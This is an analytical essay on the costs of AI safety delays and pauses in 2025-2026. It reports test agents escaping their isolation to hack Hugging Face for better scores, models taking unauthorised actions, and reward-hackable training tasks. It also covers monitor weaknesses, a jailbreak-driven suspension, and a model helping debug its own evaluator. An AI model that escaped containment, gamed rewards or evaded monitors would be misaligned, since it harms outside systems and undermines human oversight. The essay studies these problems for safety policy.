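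A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because people often like flattery, and a trial that measures whether users prefer the new version can make the fault look like an improvement. If OpenAI had treated flattery as a possible harm in its analysis, it would have had a reason to test for it separately. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it still had the old model and could switch back.

A developer loses that option when it publishes a model's weights. In July 2025, days before the planned release, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for the second time that summer. The Greek news site Liberal, citing TechCrunch, reports that Sam Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas first. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. It never announced a particular fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra tests changed anything.

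### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and the model stayed offline for about 18 days. The administration cited a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic didn't think the problem justified a shutdown. Critics pointed out that the jailbreak demonstration had revealed only software flaws that older public models could also find, and that a model can hardly help people fix software without showing them the flaws.

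More technical analysis might not have prevented this suspension. Anthropic already had filters against cyber misuse, and both it and the government knew that a model good at repairing code can help an attacker. But they hadn't agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before the model went offline. A safety case with a stated limit might have given them something specific to argue about, but only if the government had accepted the limit beforehand.

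### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have been isolated, but the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face's real systems. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the agents were trying to get a better score rather than pursuing a longer-term plan (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

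OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped its frontier models from doing any work in its research clusters that could involve running code or using tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly soon. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

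The largest planned training run did not start until 28 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that researchers couldn't proceed until their work met the new requirements and would wait "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

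OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't say how much money, staff time or computing time the work took, so readers can't compare that with what the same work would have taken earlier.

While these repairs were under way, OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

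It's hard to say how much each problem contributed to the delay. Fortune (2026) reports an explanation that the release slipped by weeks because everything stopped after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI would have needed stronger safeguards for a Critical model even without the break-in. Astra also came out only eight weeks after GPT-5.6, so the delay isn't obvious from release dates alone.

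### Anthropic's summer pauses

After OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training some unreleased models for several weeks. That pause followed incidents Anthropic reported in late July, so it had probably begun before the company made its statement about safeguards.

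Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, KTVU reports. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Nolan, Anthropic said the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic and OpenAI also blamed training tasks that reward cheating.

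Anthropic responded much as OpenAI had. It built a system that watches a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from a test, and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. This took their time away from product work, but Anthropic started moving them before it knew about all of these incidents, so late discovery wasn't the only reason.

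Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer. Google's happened in May but became public only on 18 September, after a newspaper asked about it. So several developers had wrongly assumed that their tests were isolated. If they had shared near misses sooner, one company's accident could have prompted the others to check their own tests.

### OpenAI's September pause

When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff expected an automatic shutdown, but it didn't happen. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that this caused confusion and that the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI hadn't made sure that an alert would stop the model. Its Control Room system can now stop a model in 35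 seconds.

During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI gave source code and hints to the agents testing its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice.

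The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research wrote on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

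The 11-day pause in September had little visible effect on releases. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out two days after it began, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. OpenAI had probably finished training these models already, so the pause would mostly have delayed later ones.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal said the company had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

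OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it replaced the cancelled model, customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. But OpenAI may always have intended to release GPT-6.2 in November, in which case customers missed one version and got the next on time.

The pre-release check worked in this case, because OpenAI found the problem before outside customers had the model. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the cause. OpenAI would need evidence from other tests that GPT-6.2 had improved in general.

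### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, didn't meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. He said the company had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

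News reports differ on what the six-week figure refers to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies it to the public release of a model. Scripps News and an Associated Press story carried by WPXI apply it to pretraining, which fits the move from November to January better. Anthropic could extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and the pause on releases has no published end date.

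Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay to pretraining. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress would be like losing about twelve weeks a year earlier. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while pretraining waits.

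Anthropic is using the delay partly to reassign staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others. A hundred people working for six weeks provide 600 person-weeks. But many of the first group came from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, and some of them might have had less to do during the delay anyway, so the transfers may have displaced less other work than that.

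The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said AI tools were uncovering faults on this scale across the industry. Some of these repairs count as rework, because a careful review could have found the faults when engineers wrote the software. Other faults may have been impractical to find until AI models became good at looking for them.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors' demand for fast releases and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

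Waiting to use a new model sets research back by less than the length of the wait, because staff can keep using the older model. In an invented example, research goes twice as fast with the older model as with none, and would go 2.2 times as fast with the new one. In 14 days with the older model, researchers do work that would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets them back 1.3 days. If the new model made research four times as fast, the setback would be seven days. A larger improvement therefore means a longer setback, but it also makes the wait more important for safety.

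Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he doesn't put a figure on the loss. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because shares move for many reasons and Anthropic had been publicly traded for only 11 days.

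### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. OpenAI says the increase varies considerably between kinds of work. Small detectors first examine the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. When a detector finds something suspicious, larger and more expensive AI systems investigate.

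Monitoring during training requires more chips or more time. If a training job uses 80% of its computing power for monitored inference and the rest for updating weights, monitoring adds 16% to the job's total computing. The developer can use 16% more chips and finish on schedule, or use the same chips and extend a 30-day job to nearly 35 days.

On those numbers, three such jobs in a row would add more than the 11 days OpenAI lost in September. Monitoring would save time if it prevented one such pause in every two jobs, but OpenAI still paused in September even though its monitoring caught the incident quickly. Monitoring can limit the damage from an escape and help staff find the cause, but a careful developer may still stop work until it has fixed the weakness.

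Safety measures can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when another company's software runs the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

### Have misuse classifiers become cheaper?

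Anthropic's research suggests that misuse classifiers now need much less computing power. In early 2025, the company reported that one version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a newer design that used one-fortieth as much computing power as a comparison classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. The company used different comparisons in the two studies, so dividing one result by the other would not accurately measure the improvement.

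Much of the saving came from checking in stages. A detector that uses little compute examines every exchange, and a classifier that uses more examines only those the detector flags as suspicious. If the detector uses 1% of the model's own compute and passes 5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses 20%, the average is 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can run a thorough check if few conversations need it. The weak point is the detector, because any exchange it misses never reaches the classifier.

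The filters blocked fewer requests in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, so they interrupted people less often, but this doesn't show whether they needed less computing. Three weeks after launching Fable 5.2, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases. It had made its filters less intrusive for one generation of models but still needed better ones for the next. Lower running costs don't bring a launch forward if a more capable model needs a filter that is still unfinished.

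### Launches with safeguards prepared in advance

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of stronger protections for models that might help beginners make biological weapons. The company applied these protections as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It had published research on suitable filters almost four months earlier.

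OpenAI took a similar approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. In June 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. It launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July with those safeguards turned on, treating the system as High although it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a beginner meaningful help in causing severe harm.

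Neither company announced a safety delay for these launches, as one would expect if preparation worked. However, nobody outside the companies knows when they first hoped to release the products, or how much other work they postponed to build the safeguards. Biological misuse was also a familiar risk with a fairly clear remedy, because developers already knew how to filter conversations. They had less experience containing agents that could attack other computers.

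Some of the time that Anthropic appeared to save through preparation may have come from dropping a requirement. In 2023 it promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3, including both the capability thresholds and the tests that would warn of them. By the time Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had defined the thresholds but not the detailed warning tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked.

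Astra shows how quickly preparation can become outdated. By February 2026, OpenAI had safeguards for models at the High level in cybersecurity, and it strengthened them with each launch. Six months later it had a model that might be at the Critical level, for which filters on the finished product weren't enough.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company had about 16 months' notice. On 18 August 2026 a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to systems that met the new standard. OpenAI could have built and tested more of these systems before it needed them, even if it couldn't have predicted when a model would reach the Critical level or exactly which attacks the model could carry out. The pause would probably have been shorter.

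### Which problems could earlier analysis have caught?

Earlier analysis could plausibly have prevented much of the Hugging Face incident. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, and didn't monitor every research job in which models used tools. A threat model for cyber evaluations should have considered what would happen if an agent skilled at hacking escaped the test. The developer could then have asked the ordinary STPA questions of who would notice and who could stop it.

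OpenAI's later tests support this view. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if staff had taken two and a half hours to stop the agents, as they did in September, they would have stopped them more than a day before the break-in.

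OpenAI also built a simulation with traps that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol fell for the traps in 56% of tests. If the tests are independent, running five would have a 98% chance of revealing the behaviour at least once. Such a test would have been quick to run before July, but OpenAI designed it after learning what had gone wrong. That knowledge makes it much easier to choose the right test, so these results overstate how likely an earlier team was to find the problem.

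OpenAI might also have found the September fault earlier if it had run the attack tests that it later ran during the pause. The fault was a mistake in a setting, and those tests found other mistakes of the same general kind within days. The failed automatic shutdown would have been even easier to find, because staff could have set off a false alarm and watched whether the run stopped.

Analysis before training would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra. A threat model could have identified the danger of an agent that exceeds its authority, but OpenAI already tested for this, and it had to train the model to find out how persistent this version would be. More frequent tests during training might have exposed the problem a few weeks sooner and saved some computing power, but they wouldn't have made the model safe to release.

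Some failures may appear only when people or other agents use a model, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tests of individual agents can't always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer can test large groups of agents before relying on them, but may not be able to reproduce every combination of tasks and tools. For failures that testing misses, a fast way to detect and stop the agents is more useful than a longer list of predictions.

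### Did the delays save time overall?

OpenAI said in November that its new requirements slow releases. This is consistent with these cases, but it doesn't show whether the requirements add time overall, because the company can count the days a model waits for a review but not the pauses that the review prevented.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, for 14 and 11 days, or 25 days in total. As a rough guide, if earlier analysis would have prevented both pauses, a developer releasing ten models a year could spend two and a half extra days on each model before the analysis took more time than it saved. If the analysis would have prevented only the September pause, the limit would be about one day per model.

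This estimate leaves out the longer wait for OpenAI's largest run, the work of securing its research systems and the damage to other organisations. Including them would justify more analysis. But OpenAI would have needed many of the same security improvements for Astra even if no agent had escaped, so with earlier analysis it would have done that work sooner rather than avoided it. A delay to one training run also doesn't necessarily delay a release by the same amount, since developers work on several models at once.

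No developer has published a comparison of lead times with and without early risk analysis. To make one, a developer would need to record each model's planned release date before testing began, its actual release date, when staff found each serious problem, and how long they spent fixing it. The developer could then compare models that had early analysis with similar ones that didn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because developers are likely to analyse their riskiest models most carefully, and those models would probably take longest to release whether or not the analysis helped.

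## Does competition cut testing short, and can a developer afford to wait?

A developer that believes early analysis saves time overall could still skip some of it when a rival is about to launch. Testing comes late in a model's development, so if earlier work overruns and the launch date stays the same, testers have less time. Since 2023, journalists and outside evaluators have reported how long testers had with a handful of models. Many of the figures come from testers or former staff, who usually want more time.

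### How long testers have had

| Model | Release | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Nine days for OpenAI's safety staff |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers, three weeks for METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About four weeks for METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Less than two weeks for Apollo Research |

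The rows measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 cover everything OpenAI did to test and adjust the model before release, while each later figure covers testing by one team or one outside group. Testing clearly became much shorter after GPT-4, but these figures don't show a steady decline since 2024.

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a rival affecting a release schedule. The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted to launch the model before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that the company invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

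In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that staff and outside groups had days for testing that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. Most of the article's sources were anonymous, and not every group was limited to days, since METR had three weeks with o3.

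A short test can also end without any conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

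Some developers have also published their safety reports late. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model beforehand and that the first version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in late August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. The developers may have tested these models on time, but in each case people were using the model before outsiders could check the developer's reasoning. Laws in Europe and California now require reports around the time of release.

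OpenAI's reason for leaving out GPT-4.1 shows a problem with such exemptions. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI updated the day after that release, incremental updates need a full review only if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities. The company can't find such an increase without testing for it, so the exemption is safe only if the quick tests that come first can detect one.

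### Can automated tests make up for lost time?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Preparedness Framework says OpenAI needs automated tests, with slower studies as an occasional check, because advances in reasoning let it produce better models with less training and therefore release them more often.

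This is a good reply for faults that are common and easy to recognise. In its three weeks with o3, METR found that the model tried to cheat in 1% to 2% of its task attempts. At a rate of 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and a developer with enough computing power can run 300 attempts in parallel in an afternoon.

The reply is weaker when each experiment depends on the one before it. Suppose a red team needs 40 tries to find a way around a new safeguard, and each try takes a day because the team has to study the last result before choosing the next. More computers won't bring 40 days down to five. AI agents might shorten each day's work, but then the developer is relying on a model to test another model, or even itself. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. The system card acknowledges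 that a misaligned model could use this kind of opportunity to influence its own results.

Automation also can't speed up the slower studies much. The laboratory trial with novices came out after OpenAI had replaced GPT-5, so automated tests on the newer models go unchecked until somebody runs another such trial. Automated testing therefore makes up for much of the lost time when the dangers are known, but much less when nobody has thought to test for them.

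### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the incentive to cut back on safety work when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

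A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is how much the team minds losing, which the paper calls enmity. At e = 0, the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at e = 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives the follower an expected score of about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back only when:

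s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can take full precautions if its lead, Δ, is at least e. If its lead is smaller, it has to cut its safety level to Δ/e or lose the race.

Suppose full precautions take ten weeks, the leader is two weeks ahead (Δ = 0.2), and e is 0.5. If the leader takes all ten weeks, the follower can win by taking slightly less than eight. Its expected score is then about 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it loses safely. The leader foresees this and cuts its precautions to four weeks. This creates a 60% chance of disaster and lowers the expected scores to 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower, from 1 and 0.5 with full precautions. Both teams would prefer full precautions, but neither can bring about that outcome by being more careful on its own.

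The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Leader's advantage | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Two weeks | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Five weeks | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also raise the danger. More surprisingly, information about the teams' relative positions can raise it too, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is can work out how much safety to give up. AI developers have plenty of this information because they compare their models on public leaderboards within days of release.

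### Where the model fits badly

The model has one race and one prize, but the lead among AI developers changes hands every few weeks and companies in second place still make money. OpenAI says it wants an ecosystem "in which many companies can succeed", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. If developers believe many can succeed, e is small and a short lead is enough for them to take full precautions. If they came to think that the first company to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, e would rise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its delay.

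A disaster in the model also hurts every team equally. Most real incidents are far less severe, and they hurt the hasty developer more than its rivals. The US government took Fable 5 offline for about 18 days, and OpenAI twice stopped training after its agents escaped. Suppose that in the example above a failure lowers the responsible team's score by an extra amount f. The follower's expected score from overtaking a fully careful leader then falls to 0.8 − 0.2f, so it prefers to hold back once f is greater than 1.5, or one and a half times the prize. An 18-day suspension probably isn't that large a penalty for a company that expects to lead the market, though a long ban or the loss of its main customers might be.

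Precautions can slow a company down, but Amodei argues that they also help Anthropic recruit. He describes asking new staff to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice had persuaded them. After a few people have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". Amodei is describing his own company, and the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

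He also thinks that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set this example, which speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can also influence the others, though less strongly. So even if the recruiting effect is real, it may not justify taking the lead.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that applies if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, but it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

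The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards do little good if an attacker can use a rival's unprotected model. This is true if the attacker knows about both models and finds them equally useful. But the third condition compares OpenAI only with the developer that lowered its standards, so the least careful company sets the minimum standard for every developer with a similar policy. The first condition also allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes, since the risk each developer adds can seem small next to the risk from a reckless rival.

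The requirement to announce the change is probably the best protection, because customers, regulators and OpenAI's own staff could object. It would work less well if outsiders couldn't check what the rival had done.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) that the company had hoped such promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. He argued that a company that stopped training frontier models while others carried on would have no credibility when talking about the risks. Staying at the frontier also lets Anthropic study the most capable models.

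Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the original policy, gave another reason. He said the promise pressured staff to play down a model's capabilities in internal risk assessments, because a high rating could stop the company's work. If he's right, a strict rule can make those assessments less reliable. The same could happen under any threshold that triggers a pause, including one set by law, unless someone with no stake in the release decides whether the model has crossed it.

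Anthropic says it will still follow the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. In the race model, a developer with a large enough lead can take full precautions without losing, so it gives up little by making a promise limited to that situation. The promise may also rarely apply, because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted the argument as logical on its own terms but found the change unsettling. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and Hashim thought "will not" would be more accurate. In his view, the company that presented itself as the most careful had shown that voluntary promises don't work.

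Anthropic's conduct since then supports both sides to some extent. It delayed its next model in November although no rival had agreed to do the same, so a company can wait without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of the wait and the standard for ending it, and it could drop either without breaking its word. OpenAI also paused its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common rules, but doesn't say how large the disadvantage was.

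### Proposals for common rules

If the race model is roughly right, developers should welcome a rule that binds all of them, since each could then take precautions without falling behind the others. Several such rules were under consideration at the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Legal force | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside assessment, reports to a board committee | None | Six companies signed on 29 September |
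| SAFA, an industry standards body | Shared standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not a government regulator | In September, planners hoped to launch it by early 2027 |
| Paris call | Some independent testing, early warnings, emergency shutdowns | Enforcement unclear | Six countries and ten companies had signed by late November |
| Amodei's principles | Mandatory testing, a wait before new models help build others, safety thresholds | Would be federal law | Outline published on 30 November |
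| OpenAI's thresholds | Proof of adequate safeguards before each step in capability | Left open | Proposal published on 30 November |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the accord's commitments hardly go beyond what frontier developers were already doing, but that the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards may matter more.

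Such meetings are legally risky, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei has said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. If the accord works as a waiver, it removes an obstacle to the cooperation needed under the race model. A court might not treat it as one, and the document leaves open whether its commitments will later become law.

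OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies are going ahead without government oversight.

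Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a joint body with the government. The Chinese journalist Li Jia (李佳) relays The Information's account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House considered the idea and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

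SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, or how it would share that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources. They didn't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though a model that reached the relevant capability level could come under the standards later. A rule that leaves out a serious competitor doesn't remove the incentive to race. The Paris call has a similar gap. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed it.

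### Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds

Amodei wants Congress to act. In June he argued for mandatory outside testing and for government power to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models, the Miami Herald reports. His November outline has five parts. Companies would assess risks each time they start to train or internally deploy a frontier model, according to Constantin. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve AI, and block models that reach certain thresholds unless safety has kept pace.

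Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement is a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model can be used to improve later ones. The wait applies only to that use, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* explains, so customers could have the model as soon as it passed the other checks. The rule would give people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one, but it would add no testing time before launch. Only the mandatory tests could add that time, and the amount would depend on how long the law gave the testers.

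Thezvi supports most of the outline but doubts that it is strong enough. The major developers already test their models and bring in outsiders, so a law that requires tests without saying who judges them would change little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and uses another for its real decisions, and he expects less cooperative companies to exploit such gaps more. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

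Others think slowing down is the wrong goal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want the industry to limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit as safeguards improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 November.

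OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the n pieces that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers already calculate something equivalent during pretraining, so the measure takes little extra work and is hard to improve by tuning a model for a particular exam.

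Comparing perplexity between companies is much harder, because they split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in 16. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it in two, gives each half a probability of one in four, and has a perplexity of 4. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per piece, but they would also have to agree on which texts to use and make sure no model had trained on them.

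Pachocki acknowledges the problem of comparison, and also that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch. This gap is serious because much of a current model's ability comes from reasoning and tools. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed, but the figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Under the race model, publishing capabilities without a binding rule could make the race worse, because rivals would learn exactly how close they are.

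The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

### Arguments against slowing down

People who oppose a slowdown point first to what AI can do for medicine, science and business. Altman and Amodei both accept this argument up to a point, and Amodei gives the benefits as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. The strength of the argument depends on what a rule delays. A mandatory test that holds back a finished model keeps it from people who could use it immediately. If the wait applies only to research on later models, customers can still use the newest one, and the loss comes later, when its successors arrive late.

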